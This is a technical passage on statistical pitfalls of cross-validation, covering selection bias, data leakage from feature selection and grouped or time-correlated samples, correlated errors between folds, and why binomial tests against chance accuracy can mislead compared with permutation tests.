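Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2009), in *A Bias Correction for the Minimum Error Rate in Cross-Validation*, estimate the bias from results that the analyst already has. Let $e_k(\theta)$ be the error in fold k with setting θ. Let $\hat\theta$ be the setting with the lowest error over all folds, and $\hat\theta_k$ the setting with the lowest error in fold k alone. The estimated bias is

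$$\widehat{\text{Bias}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[e_k(\hat{\theta}) - e_k(\hat{\theta}_k)\right]$$

The analyst adds this to the lowest cross-validated error. The idea is that picking the best setting for one fold makes that fold's result look too good, much as picking the best setting overall does for the overall result.

Tibshirani and Tibshirani tried the correction on gene measurements from 128 tissue samples, 88 healthy and 40 from tumours of the central nervous system. They used half the samples for training and half for testing. Adding the estimated bias of 2.7 percentage points to the lowest cross-validated error of 4.7% gave a corrected error of 7.4%, compared with 8% on the test half. Over 100 repetitions, the corrected error averaged 7.3% and the test error 7.8%.

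The correction is less reliable when the folds are very small. In null simulations with 40 examples, 1,000 features and ten folds, it raised the average estimated error of shrunken centroids from 38.4% to 51.1%, close to the true 50%, but it raised that of a nearest-neighbour classifier from 43.0% to 57.7%. With four examples per fold, each fold's error moves in steps of 25 percentage points, and some setting will often get all four right by luck, so the formula overestimates the bias. With five folds, the corrected error was 52.4%.

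A second shortcut, from *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017), uses a table of every setting's cross-validated prediction for every person. The analyst draws people from the table at random with replacement, finds the best setting for that sample, and scores it on the people left out of the sample. Averaging the scores over many draws gives an estimate that accounts for the selection of the best setting, without any new training.

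Both shortcuts assume that, for any one setting, the predictions in each fold were made without test information. If the analyst selected features on the full dataset, every entry in the table is already too optimistic, and neither method can detect it. Both methods also account only for the versions that the analyst records. Someone who tries three classifiers, two ways of cleaning the data and several random seeds, then reports the best combination, has tuned the analysis by hand. The sign of this in a paper is a detailed, unexplained choice of settings reported with an ordinary cross-validated score.

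### How the optimism changes with sample size

Varma and Simon kept the sample at 40. Vabalas and colleagues varied it from 20 to 1,000, using random noise with 50 features, and ran each analysis 50 times at every sample size. When they selected features and tuned settings on the full dataset before cross-validating, the average accuracy was well above 50%. The excess was largest in small samples but still visible with 1,000 examples. Nested cross-validation and a single split into training and test data both stayed close to 50% at all sizes. (Vabalas and colleagues call the leaky version "K-fold CV", but the fault lies in what they did before the folds, not in the use of K folds.)

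They also tested the two sources of leakage separately. When only feature selection was done outside the folds, accuracy was significantly above 50% at every sample size. When only tuning was done outside, accuracy was significantly above 50% at 56% of the sample sizes for a support vector machine and at one sample size for logistic regression. Feature selection was the larger problem in this design, which cut 50 features to ten. But tuning alone added 8 to 12 points in Varma and Simon's simulations, which had far more features and only 40 examples. The leaky analysis also overestimated accuracy more when the ratio of features to examples was higher and, for the support vector machine, when more settings were tried.

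When Vabalas and colleagues added a real signal to ten of the 50 features, accuracy from nested cross-validation rose with sample size and levelled off at about 77% from roughly 700 examples. The leaky analysis often produced perfect scores with fewer than 60 examples, and its accuracy did not show the usual rise with sample size. Accuracy that falls as a study recruits more people is therefore a reason to look for leakage.

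Published studies show the same pattern. In 55 studies that used machine learning to distinguish autistic from non-autistic people, Vabalas and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between the logarithm of the sample size and the reported accuracy. Leakage would produce such a pattern, but so would selective publication. Accuracy estimates vary more among small studies, so if only high estimates are published, small published studies will report higher accuracy than large ones even if every study kept its test data separate. Larger studies may also recruit a more varied group of people, who are harder to classify.

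### Related examples on both sides of the split

Nesting cannot help if the outer split leaks, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) points out for data that come in groups. Suppose a study has ten scans from each of 20 people, and the analyst randomly divides the 200 scans into ten folds. For almost every test scan, the training set will contain other scans of the same person with the same label. A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training scan could reach 100% accuracy by recognising individuals, even if the disease has no effect on the scans, but it would be right half the time for new patients.

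Measurements close together in time cause the same problem. Schreiber and Krekelberg (2013), in *The Statistical Analysis of Multi-Voxel Patterns in Functional Imaging*, simulated an experiment in which a person in a brain scanner alternates between two conditions in 32-second blocks, with one measurement every two seconds. The simulated brain activity was independent random noise, unrelated to the conditions. Because this type of scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow brain activity slowly, Schreiber and Krekelberg smoothed the noise over time with a standard response curve, which made neighbouring measurements similar. They also dropped the first half of each block to limit spillover from the one before.

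When Schreiber and Krekelberg trained a support vector machine on a random 80% of the time points and tested it on the rest, the average accuracy was always well above 50%, because most test points had neighbours in the training set with similar noise and the same label. Accuracy was highest with many voxels (the small cubes of brain tissue that a scanner measures) and few time points. Each voxel adds some spurious information, and in a short experiment more of the test points lie close to training points. When they instead held out whole blocks, one from each condition at a time, the median accuracy over 5,000 null datasets at each length of experiment was indistinguishable from 50%.

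Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Multivariate classification of neuroimaging data with nested subclasses*, studied the problem more generally. A subclass, in their terms, is a set of related examples within one class, such as the repeated measurements of one person or the repeated showings of one picture. They derived how far subclasses raise the accuracy of a linear classifier when the classes do not differ and examples from every subclass appear in both training and test data. With m subclasses per class, the expected accuracy is

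$$1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{2\left(\frac{m}{\rho} - 1\right)}$$

Here ρ is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variance within a class that comes from differences between subclasses, which here are people. If ρ is zero, the accuracy is 50%. If ρ is one half, the accuracy is 62.3% with two people per class and 55.1% with ten. Recruiting more people therefore reduces the bias, but collecting more examples from the same people does not. In simulations by Jamalabadi and colleagues, the bias was larger when each example contained more measurements, since people can then differ in more ways.

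The overestimate can be large. Jamalabadi and colleagues recorded electrical brain activity while ten people looked at faces and ten others looked at houses, with 30 recordings per person. Two-fold cross-validation with random folds gave an accuracy of 82.4%. To find out how much of this came from differences between individuals, they formed two artificial classes, each with all the recordings from five people who had seen faces and five who had seen houses. Over 1,000 such regroupings, the average accuracy was still 78.5%, even though the classes no longer differed in what people had seen, so most of the apparent success came from differences between individuals.

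They also use this regrouping as their adjusted test, which compares 82.4% with the regrouped results instead of with 50%. By that comparison, 82.4% was unusually high, though narrowly (p < 0.045). In another experiment, they classified brain responses to ten digits and ten letters, each shown repeatedly. When they shuffled individual trials, 16 of 38 recording sessions were significant, but when they kept all the trials for each digit or letter together, only 11 were.

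The adjusted test has limits. Both classes must have the same number of subclasses, and the analyst has to know what those subclasses are. Each class needs about six, because four allow only 18 regroupings and six allow 200. The test can also miss weak effects when subclasses differ a lot. Most importantly, it corrects the p-value but not the accuracy, so 82.4% is still a misleading estimate of how well the classifier would do on new people.

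To correct the accuracy as well, the analyst has to keep related examples in the same fold. With ten people per class, the analyst could use five folds, each with two people from each class, and the advice on exact stratification then applies to people instead of scans. Which examples count as related depends on the intended use. A device that its owner will calibrate can learn from the owner's earlier sessions, so it is enough to keep each session within one fold, but a diagnostic test for new patients needs all of a person's data in one fold. If the classifier will predict the future, the test data should come later than the training data. Inner folds should keep the same groups together, or tuning will favour settings that recognise individuals well.

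Readers can look for this leak by comparing the number of examples with the number of people. If a study has 600 recordings from 20 people and says only that it used ten-fold cross-validation, recordings from the same person probably appear in both the training and test data. *On the Evaluation Protocol of Gesture Recognition for UAV-based Rescue Operation* (2026) lists unusually high accuracy, very smooth learning curves and a lack of confusion between classes as symptoms. Shuffling individual labels would not reveal the leak, because it also breaks the link between a person and a label.

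### How common and how large leakage is

Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, kept by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, is a running list of papers that have found leakage in published research. In May 2024 it covered 41 papers, which identified 648 affected studies in 30 fields. The affected share varies widely. It was 18 of 122 studies in one brain-imaging survey, 23 of 41 in a genomics survey and 39 of 50 in a radiology survey. These figures do not give an overall rate, since the list includes only surveys that found errors.

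Two studies measured the size of the effect by running a clean and a leaky analysis on the same data. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (Sharma, 2026) used eight datasets, and *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) used up to 2,047. Both measured AUC, which the table gives in points on a 0–100 scale.

| Source of leakage | Average gain, Sharma | Average gain, Roth |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling features with the mean and spread of all examples | 0.0 | 0.0 |
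| Replacing categories with their average label over all examples | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| Selecting features on all examples | 1.9 | 0.1 to 1.8 |
| Copying some test examples into the training set | 1.5 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| Choosing the best of ten configurations on the test data | not measured | 4.0 |

Steps that use the labels or reuse test examples inflate the accuracy estimate far more than steps that use only the measurements. Scaling inside each fold is still correct and takes almost no extra effort, but a reviewer with limited time should ask about feature selection first.

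The averages probably understate the danger for small studies. Half of Roth's datasets had more than 1,900 examples, and the median number of features was 18. Selecting features in advance added only 0.1 points on ordinary datasets with fewer features than examples. It added 1.8 points where there was more than one feature for every ten examples, and up to 10 points where there were about as many features as examples. Gene-expression studies can have 100 features for every example. Choosing the best of ten configurations added 11.5 points with 50 examples and 4.8 with 1,000. Roth measured this gain against a configuration picked at random, so it includes real differences between configurations as well as luck. Roth attributes about 95% of the gain in the small samples to luck, while about 90% of the gain in samples of 10,000 reflects real differences.

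The figures for related examples are also probably too low. Roth found that splitting groups between training and test sets added 1 point, but could test this on only one dataset because most public datasets no longer contain the columns that identify people. On 14 datasets with genuine timestamps, ignoring the order of events added an average of 2.3 points.

Comparisons between published studies suggest larger effects. *Evaluating Reliability in Machine Learning Models for Early Chronic Kidney Disease Prediction* (2026) found that reported accuracy rose with the severity of leakage, and estimated the average inflation at more than 15%. But the studies it compared used different data and methods, so some of the difference in accuracy may have other causes.

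### Scatter that remains without leakage

All of these leaks shift the average result. Even without them, a single result on null data can be far from 50%. Vabalas and colleagues don't keep these two effects clearly separate when they argue against Combrisson and Jerbi's view that small samples give accuracies above chance level through random variation. The nested estimates in Vabalas and colleagues' simulations averaged 50%, but individual runs varied widely, and a team with one dataset sees only one run.

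Part of this scatter comes from dependence between predictions, which remains even after leakage is removed. In Schreiber and Krekelberg's simulation, holding out whole blocks brought the median accuracy to 50%, but accuracies between 60% and 70% were not unusual. Their shortest experiment kept 80 time points. If these were independent coin flips, 60% or more would be correct about 5% of the time, and 70% or more less than once in 1,000. But neighbouring time points share much of their noise, so the classifier tends to get them right or wrong together. The classifiers from different folds are also dependent, because they are trained on largely the same blocks.

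## Why results from different folds are correlated

Cross-validation results can be dependent even if the people in a study are independent of one another. In ten-fold cross-validation on 100 people, for example, the same classifier labels all ten people in a fold. If an unrepresentative training set makes that classifier worse than usual, it will probably mislabel more of the ten, so errors within a fold tend to occur together.

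A different classifier labels the people in each fold, but any two training sets share n(K − 2)/K examples, here 80 of the 90 people in each. A patient with very unusual measurements is in nine of the ten training sets and can make all nine of the resulting classifiers less accurate.

Each person is also a test example for one classifier and a training example for all the others, so the results would be dependent even if the training sets did not overlap. Bengio and Grandvalet (2004), in *No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation*, point this out for two-fold cross-validation, in which each half of the data trains one classifier and tests the other.

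The majority-vote classifier shows how results from different folds can be correlated even when neither the training sets nor the test sets overlap. Suppose each person's label is a coin flip, and 27 of the 50 people in the first half are patients. If the second half has 28 patients, both classifiers predict "patient". The one trained on the first half scores 56% on the second, and the one trained on the second half scores 54% on the first. If the second half has only 22 patients, the classifier trained on the first half still predicts "patient" and scores 44% on the second. The classifier trained on the second half predicts "healthy" and scores 46% on the first. In both cases, the two results fall on the same side of 50%.

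### The variance of a cross-validated accuracy

Let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction for person i is wrong and 0 if it is right. The average of these errors, $\bar{e}$, is one minus the accuracy, so it has the same variance as the accuracy. The variance of an average is the sum of all the covariances, divided by n²:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

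With 100 people this sum has 10,000 terms, but Bengio and Grandvalet show that the terms take only three different values. The examples are independent draws from one population, and their order makes no difference to the learning algorithm, so a term for two different people depends only on whether they are in the same fold. Let m = n/K be the number of people in a fold.

| Type of term | Value | Number of terms | With 100 people and ten folds |
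|---|---|---|---|
| A person's error with itself | $s^2$, the variance of one error | n | 100 |
| Two people in the same fold | $w$, the within-fold covariance | n(m − 1) | 900 |
| Two people in different folds | $g$, the between-fold covariance | n(n − m) | 9,000 |

Multiplying each value by its number of terms and dividing by n² gives

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{s^2}{n} + \frac{m-1}{n}\,w + \frac{n-m}{n}\,g$$

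If the error rate is p, then s² = p(1 − p), and the first term is the variance that the binomial test uses. That variance is therefore correct only if the other two terms sum to zero.

In this setting, w cannot be negative. Once a classifier is fixed, its errors on two new people are independent, so w is the variance of the classifier's true accuracy across training sets. If the labels are coin flips, every classifier has a true accuracy of 50% and w is zero, so any extra variance in a test against chance comes from g alone.

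### A correlation of 0.01

Suppose that n = 100 and s² = 0.25, and that every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.01. Both covariances are then 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{e}) = \frac{0.25}{100} + \frac{99}{100} \times 0.0025 \approx 0.0050$$

The variance is almost exactly twice the binomial value of 0.0025, which raises the standard deviation from 5.0 to 7.1 percentage points. About 50 independent predictions would give the same variance, which is half the number the analyst counts.

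A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in a single pair, but in a sample of 100 people, each person forms a pair with 99 others. If all pairs have correlation ρ, the binomial variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of people. In this example, the variance is multiplied by 1.99.

Underestimating the standard deviation makes false positives much more common in a significance test. With the normal approximation, a one-sided test at the 5% level requires an accuracy 1.645 standard deviations above chance. An analyst who thinks the standard deviation is 5.0 points sets the threshold at 58.2%. That is only 1.17 true standard deviations above 50%, and chance alone produces a result that high about 12% of the time. Simulations with real classifiers have also produced false positive rates above 5%.

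Some analysts use the ten fold accuracies instead, dividing their standard deviation by √10 to get a standard error. This takes account of w but not of g. If v is the variance of one fold's accuracy, the expected value of the squared standard error is (v − g)/K, while the true variance is

$$\frac{v}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,g$$

The estimate is too low by exactly g, because correlation makes the folds' accuracies rise or fall together and so does not show in the differences between them. In the example, the estimated standard error is about 5.0 points instead of 7.1, no better than the binomial value. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) likewise traces the bias of a naive variance estimate to the between-fold covariance. Kohavi points out that when a majority-vote classifier scores 0% under leave-one-out, it does so in every fold,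 so the spread is zero and the estimate looks perfectly reliable.

### How large the covariances are

Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three components in simulations of ten-fold cross-validation. They used linear regression with 30 features and squared error, not a classifier. In one version, all examples came from the same normal distribution. In the other, 5% were outliers whose features and noise had ten times the standard deviation of the rest.

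Without outliers, g contributed a large part of the variance in small samples. In large samples, most of the variance came from s², because the algorithm learned nearly the same model from every training set. With outliers, g and s² made contributions of the same order, even with up to 20 examples per parameter. An analyst who ignored the covariances could therefore miss an amount of the same order as the true variance.

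In a separate simulation, each of ten models had its own training set and test set, with no overlap between any of the sets. Treating all the test errors as independent still underestimated the variance when estimating the learning algorithm's average performance, because errors on examples tested on the same model are correlated. The usual formula is correct for estimating the performance of one particular trained model.

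The effect can be just as strong for a classifier. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 features, only four of them informative, and trained a logistic regression that drops most features. The usual estimate of the variance was too small by a factor of about 2.65, so the 90 predictions were about as informative as 34 independent ones. If all pairs were equally correlated, a correlation below 0.02 would be enough to cause this.

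O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, separate the covariance into its sources. Let t = n − m be the size of a training set. For many learning algorithms and large samples,

$$g \approx \frac{n(K-2)/K}{t^2}\,\sigma_T^2 + \frac{2}{t}\,\gamma_0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad w \approx \frac{\sigma_T^2}{t}$$

Here $\sigma_T^2$ measures how much a classifier's true error depends on individual training examples. $\gamma_0$ is positive if the examples that are hardest to predict also do the most harm in training. Outliers often do both, which fits Bengio and Grandvalet's results. But $\gamma_0$ can be negative if the examples that are hard to predict are useful for training, as borderline cases may be. The first term of g comes from the overlap between training sets and is zero with two folds. The second term, which remains with two folds, arises because each person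 helps train the classifier that labels the other.

Putting these expressions into the variance formula gives a total extra variance of about $(\sigma_T^2 + 2\gamma_0)/n$, whatever the number of folds. O'Connell and Speiser therefore call it misleading to say that more folds raise the variance because the training sets overlap more. The extra variance also shrinks at the same rate as the binomial variance, so the ratio of extra to binomial variance need not fall as a study grows. It does fall if the algorithm minimises the same smooth measure of error that the analyst reports, because both constants then approach zero. Linear regression scored by squared error meets this condition, but accuracy is not a smooth measure and most classifiers minimise something else.

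### More folds can increase the variance on null data

O'Connell and Speiser's approximation requires the effects of single examples to be larger than the joint effects of several. This can fail on null data. If the labels are coin flips and the algorithm treats both classes alike, no single example changes the expected error from 50%, whether it is used for testing or training. All the variance then comes from joint effects, and the number of folds may matter a great deal.

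Nachum, Urbanke and Weinberger (2025), in *The Structure of Cross-Validation Error*, work this out exactly for the majority-vote classifier. For leave-one-out with an even number of people, their formula reduces to

$$g = \frac{1}{2^n}\binom{n-2}{n/2 - 1}$$

With 100 people, this is 0.020, eight times the covariance in the earlier example. The table shows results from their general formula for 100 people with coin-flip labels and random folds. If the predictions were independent, the standard deviation would be 5.0 points in every row.

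| Number of folds | People shared by two training sets | Standard deviation of the accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 of 50 | 6.4 points |
| 5 | 60 of 80 | 7.0 points |
| 10 | 80 of 90 | 7.8 points |
| 100 (leave-one-out) | 98 of 99 | 15.0 points |

The variance is roughly twice the binomial value with five folds, as in the example with a correlation of 0.01, and nine times the binomial value with leave-one-out.

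Majority vote is an extreme case because one person can change the label that everyone else gets. Kohavi's results were less clear-cut for decision trees and a simple probabilistic classifier, which were tested on seven datasets, most of them real. For both methods, the variance was high with two folds and lower with 10 to 20. For decision trees, it was high again on three datasets when Kohavi left out only one or two examples at a time. The number of folds may therefore affect a test against chance.

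### Why no formula estimates the variance without bias

Bengio and Grandvalet prove that estimating s², w and g from the data and putting them into the variance formula cannot give a variance estimate that is unbiased (correct on average) for every population.

1. The variance is made up of s², w and g, which all concern products of two errors. If an estimator also used other terms, such as products of three errors, its average would depend on other properties of the population and could not be correct for all of them. That leaves weighted sums of products $e_i e_j$.
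2. The expected value of a product is the covariance plus μ². This makes it s² + μ² for a person's error with itself, w + μ² for two people in the same fold, and g + μ² for two people in different folds. If the estimator gives these products total weights of a, b and c, its expected value is

$$a(s^2 + \mu^2) + b(w + \mu^2) + c(g + \mu^2)$$

3. This has to equal the true variance whatever the values of s², w and g. The weights must therefore be a = 1/n, b = (m − 1)/n and c = (n − m)/n.
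4. The true variance contains no μ², so μ² has to cancel, which requires a + b + c = 0. But the weights from step 3 add up to 1, so no estimator meets both requirements.

The algebra changes slightly when errors are only 0 or 1, because s² then depends on μ, but μ² still fails to cancel.

The square of the average error has an expected value of μ² plus the variance of the average, where μ is the expected error. The analyst could therefore estimate the variance by subtracting an unbiased estimate of μ², which they can get by multiplying two independent, unbiased estimates of μ. In a separate test set, the errors for any two people are independent and provide such a pair, so the usual variance formula works. In cross-validation, every error may be correlated with every other. The data show how errors differ within and between folds, but they contain only one overall average, and nobody can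 estimate how much a quantity varies from a single observation of it.

Repeating the cross-validation with new random folds does not supply a second independent observation, because the people are the same. For R independent repetitions, O'Connell and Speiser show that

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average}) = V_{\text{sampling}} + \frac{V_{\text{splitting}}}{R}$$

The first part depends on which people are in the dataset, and the second on how the analyst divides them. The spread between repetitions measures only the second part. Repeating leave-one-out would give the same accuracy every time, so in the majority-vote example, an analyst who used this spread as the uncertainty would report a standard deviation of zero instead of 15 points.

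Repetition can still make the estimate more precise. In simulations, Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, found that averaging 200 random splits instead of using one reduced the noise from testing as much as a test set about five times as large would have for one type of regression, and 15 times as large for another method. But they also show that adding splits cannot reduce the variance of the average below the covariance between the results of two splits of the same dataset.

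### When the correlations are small or negative

The binomial variance is approximately right if removing a fold hardly changes the classifier. Kohavi calls a learning algorithm stable for a dataset if it produces classifiers that make the same predictions whichever fold is left out of training, and argues that the number of correct predictions then follows the binomial distribution. The clearest example is a classifier that ignores its training data and always gives the same answer, which Nachum and colleagues use as a baseline. Its cross-validation results are independent because training has no effect.

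A simple classifier with plenty of data may come close to being stable. Kohavi expects stability to hold better with 20 folds than with ten, since each training set leaves out fewer examples. But Kohavi warns that a complex algorithm is unlikely to be stable when many examples are removed, unless it has already learned nearly as much as it can.

The binomial variance holds only if the classifiers agree within one dataset and would also have stayed nearly the same if the team had recruited different people. When 20 people split 11–9 between two classes, a majority-vote classifier predicts the same class whoever the analyst leaves out, so it meets Kohavi's definition of stability. But its prediction depends on which class happened to be more common among the people it is tested on. Across datasets of 20 people with coin-flip labels, the standard deviation of its leave-one-out accuracy is 23.8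 points, compared with a binomial value of 11.2.

Nachum and colleagues point out that as the number of folds increases, removing a fold changes the majority-vote classifier less often, but the covariance between folds grows. A check on how often the predictions change would therefore favour leave-one-out, even though it has the largest variance. Stability also depends on what the analyst wants to estimate. *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation* (2025) shows that algorithms can be stable enough for an interval around one model's error but not for an interval around the difference between two similar models, because that difference has a much smaller variance.

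The between-fold covariance can also be negative, which makes the binomial test too cautious. Bengio and Grandvalet derive the lower limit

$$g \ge -\frac{s^2 + (m-1)w}{n-m}$$

With 100 people, ten folds, s² = 0.25 and w = 0, the limit is about −0.0028. Even this small a value would reduce the total variance to zero, because it applies to 9,000 of the 10,000 terms.

Stratification can have the same effect, although fixed class sizes fall outside Bengio and Grandvalet's assumption of independent examples. If a team recruits 50 patients and 50 healthy people and uses exactly stratified folds, a majority-vote classifier scores 50% in every dataset, with no variance. This result would never be significant under a binomial test, although a valid test is allowed a false positive rate of up to 5%.

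Bengio and Grandvalet's theorem applies only to variance estimators that use nothing but the errors from cross-validation and must be unbiased for every population. An estimator with a small bias may still be useful, and an assumption about the data or the algorithm can make an unbiased one possible. For example, an unbiased estimator exists if g is known to be zero, as it is when every model has its own training and test data.

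Sampling the data differently can also help. *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators* (2013) considers a design that uses every possible training set of a given size, each with one further example for testing. It finds that the variance of the resulting error estimate has an unbiased estimator in some cases. Other methods train additional classifiers on smaller parts of the data to estimate how much the results vary.

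## Testing against chance with the binomial distribution, and what goes wrong

Because cross-validated predictions are correlated, accuracies under the null hypothesis do not follow the binomial distribution, and the binomial test gives the wrong p-value. The size of the error depends partly on what the analyst counts as a trial. Suppose a team runs ten-fold cross-validation on 100 people, repeats it ten times with new folds and averages the results. The team could enter any of three numbers as n, the number of trials.

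| What the team counts | Coin flips | Accuracy needed at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|
| The folds of one run | 10 | 90% |
| Each person once | 100 | 59% |
| Every prediction from all ten repetitions | 1,000 | 52.7% |

An average accuracy of 57% would be significant only if the team counted all 1,000 predictions, even though every row uses the same data. Counting each person once is the usual practice and distorts the test least, but it is still not correct in general.

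### Counting each person once

Noirhomme and colleagues measured how often false positives occur on null data. For each setting, they generated 10,000 datasets with 100 examples and 40 features, 50 examples and 20 features, or 30 examples and 10 features. Every feature and label was a random 0 or 1. The classifier was linear discriminant analysis, which separates the classes with a straight boundary. They ran leave-one-out once, and ten-fold, five-fold and two-fold cross-validation ten times each, averaging over the repetitions. For the binomial test, they used the number of examples as n, so they did not count the repetitions as extra data. The table shows how often each test was significant at the 5% level.

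| Scheme | Binomial, 100 examples | Binomial, 50 examples | Binomial, 30 examples | Permutation, all sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 8% | 10% | 9% | 4% |
| 10 × ten-fold | 7% | 7% | 7% | 5% |
| 10 × five-fold | 5% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 × two-fold | 0% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

A false positive rate of 8% may not look alarming, but the error grows at stricter levels. At the 1% level, the binomial test rejected 3% of the leave-one-out results, three times as many as it should. (Part of the 10% for 50 examples comes from the threshold. Noirhomme and colleagues used an approximation that accepts 31 correct out of 50, which coin flips reach 5.9% of the time.)

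If the null accuracies are roughly normal, a rate of 8% with 100 examples implies a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points instead of 5. An average correlation of only 0.005 between pairs of predictions would be enough to produce this excess.

With repeated two-fold cross-validation, the binomial test is too conservative and almost never rejects the null hypothesis. Without repetition, all four schemes gave a wider spread of accuracies than the binomial distribution, and leave-one-out gave the widest. Repeating the other three narrowed the spread by averaging out the random division into folds. Most of the narrowing came within ten repetitions, and going to 20 changed little. For two-fold cross-validation with 100 examples, the standard deviation fell to 3.5 percentage points or less. An accuracy of about 56% would then have been significant at the 5% level, so requiring the binomial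 test's 59% would miss some real effects.

The agreement for repeated five-fold cross-validation is therefore a coincidence. Correlation widened the distribution, repetition narrowed it, and in this design the two effects cancelled. They would not cancel for a team that used five folds without repeating them.

### What causes the extra spread

Noirhomme and colleagues also generated a second, independent dataset for each simulation. When they trained one classifier on the whole first dataset and tested it on the second, the accuracies followed the binomial distribution, as theory predicts. They then imitated cross-validation by training each classifier on all but one fold of the first dataset and testing it on a fold of the second. The accuracies still followed the binomial distribution, even though in leave-one-out with 100 examples, any two of the 100 classifiers shared 98 of their 99 training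 examples.

On null data whose labels are coin flips, the extra spread comes from using the same people for training and testing, so that each person's label helps to train the classifiers that predict the others' labels. Schreiber and Krekelberg blame the failure of the binomial test mainly on overlapping training sets, as does Hebart in *Statistics for MVPA*, a set of lecture slides on brain-imaging analysis. But the overlap was just as large in the two-dataset version, which showed no extra spread. If the labels in the second dataset are coin flips that played no part in training, each prediction has an independent 50% chance of being right, however similar the classifiers are.

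The number of features matters too. In another experiment, Noirhomme and colleagues varied this number from 40 to 10,000, using leave-one-out on 100 examples with a linear support vector machine.

| Features | Binomial test, 5% level | Binomial test, 1% level |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 13% | 7% |
| 100 | 7% | 3% |
| 400 | 8% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 2% |
| 4,000 | 5% | 2% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 1% |

The permutation test rejected 4% or 5% of the null datasets at the 5% level throughout. The binomial test's rejection rate also depended on the classifier. With 40 features and leave-one-out cross-validation, it rejected 13% of results from the support vector machine and 8% from linear discriminant analysis.

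Noirhomme and colleagues attribute these patterns to factors with opposing effects. Dependence between predictions widens the distribution of accuracies, while repetition narrows it by acting like a larger test set. They suggest that a large number of features also narrows it, because the classifier is more likely to pick features that fit the training data but fail on the test data, which makes high accuracies rarer. The first two effects follow from the variance of an average, but the third explanation is less convincing. On null data, a classifier's true accuracy is 50% whatever features it picks, so overfitting alone does not explain why the results should cluster more tightly around 50%, although the simulations clearly show that they do. The size and even the direction of the error depend on the combination of scheme, classifier and number of features, so no single corrected threshold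 would work for every study.

### Two patient studies with opposite errors

Noirhomme and colleagues then reanalysed two of their group's own clinical datasets. The first came from 16 people with severe brain damage who had survived a coma. Each heard the words "yes", "no", "stop" and "go" in random order and had to count how often either "yes" or "no" occurred. A classifier tried to identify the counted word from electrical brain activity. Success would show that the patient could follow a command, which distinguishes a minimally conscious state from a vegetative one.

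Each patient had 14 trials, and the chance level was 25% because there were four possible words. In the original leave-one-out analysis, two patients scored 7 out of 14 and one scored 8. The binomial p-values are 0.038 for a score of 7 and 0.010 for a score of 8, so all three results were significant. The permutation test gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.08 for the two patients who scored 7 and 0.03 for the one who scored 8, so only the last result remained significant. In that patient's shuffled data, leave-one-out reached 50% accuracy about 8% of the time, roughly twice the binomial probability.

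With ten repetitions of two-fold cross-validation, accuracies for the same three patients were 6%, 31% and 39%, all well below the binomial threshold of 50%. The third patient's 39% was still significant in the permutation test (p = 0.046), because shuffled labels rarely gave such a high accuracy under this scheme. This patient's result was therefore significant in the permutation test at both 57% and 39% accuracy, while its significance in the binomial test depended on the folds.

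One significant result among 16 patients is weak evidence, since a valid test at the 5% level would produce 0.8 false positives on average if no patient had followed the command. When the original study corrected for the number of patients, no patient's result remained significant. The permutation test removes the error caused by cross-validation, but not the error caused by testing many patients.

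In the second dataset, 14 people with Parkinson's disease and 15 healthy people had their brains scanned while they imagined standing, walking comfortably and walking briskly. The task was to classify each person as a patient or healthy, using either 140,305 voxels from the whole brain or 45,825 from areas involved in walking. Each fold held out one person from each group. For the two walking tasks combined, the whole-brain classifier reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies in the two groups) of 62%. This was significant by the permutation test but below the 66% that the binomial test required for significance.

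With the smaller set of voxels, two analyses reached 66%, and both were significant by the permutation test. The article's text reports that both were also significant by the binomial test, but the note to its results table says that no result was. The exact binomial calculation supports the note. An accuracy of 66% is about 19 correct out of 29, and coin flips would get at least 19 right 6.8% of the time, so significance would require 20 correct, or 69%.

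These successes call for some caution, because the team tried seven combinations of tasks with each of two sets of voxels, and the significance levels are not corrected for these 14 attempts. Balanced accuracy for imagined standing was also only 14%. If each prediction were an independent coin flip, 4 or fewer out of 29 would be right only about once in 20,000 runs. Such a low result probably reflects strong dependence between the predictions, of the kind that arises when the training and test means move in opposite directions.

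### Counting folds, and then counting repetitions

Some analysts treat each fold as one coin flip because the test sets do not overlap and each has an expected accuracy of 50%. Schreiber and Krekelberg tried this on 1,000 null datasets from their simulated brain-scanning experiment. Their longest version had 15 blocks of each condition, and each fold held out one block from each, giving n = 15 folds. The binomial test rejected the null hypothesis in none of the datasets, although a valid test would have rejected it in about 50.

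The threshold explains why. Coin flips produce 12 or more heads out of 15 only 1.8% of the time, but 11 or more 5.9% of the time, so a significant result needs 12 out of 15, or an average accuracy of 80%. A coin flip can only be 0 or 1, whereas a fold's score is an average over several predictions and varies much less. *Evidence against the Detectability of a Hippocampal Place Code*, a brain-imaging study, gives the variance of a fold's score S when it contains m independent predictions:

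$$\mathrm{Var}(S) = \frac{p(1-p)}{m}$$

A single coin flip has variance p(1 − p), which is m times the variance of a fold's accuracy when the fold has m independent test points. Each fold in Schreiber and Krekelberg's experiment had 16 time points, so treating its score as a single flip would overstate its variance 16-fold if the time points were independent. Neighbouring time points were similar, so the overstatement is smaller but still large.

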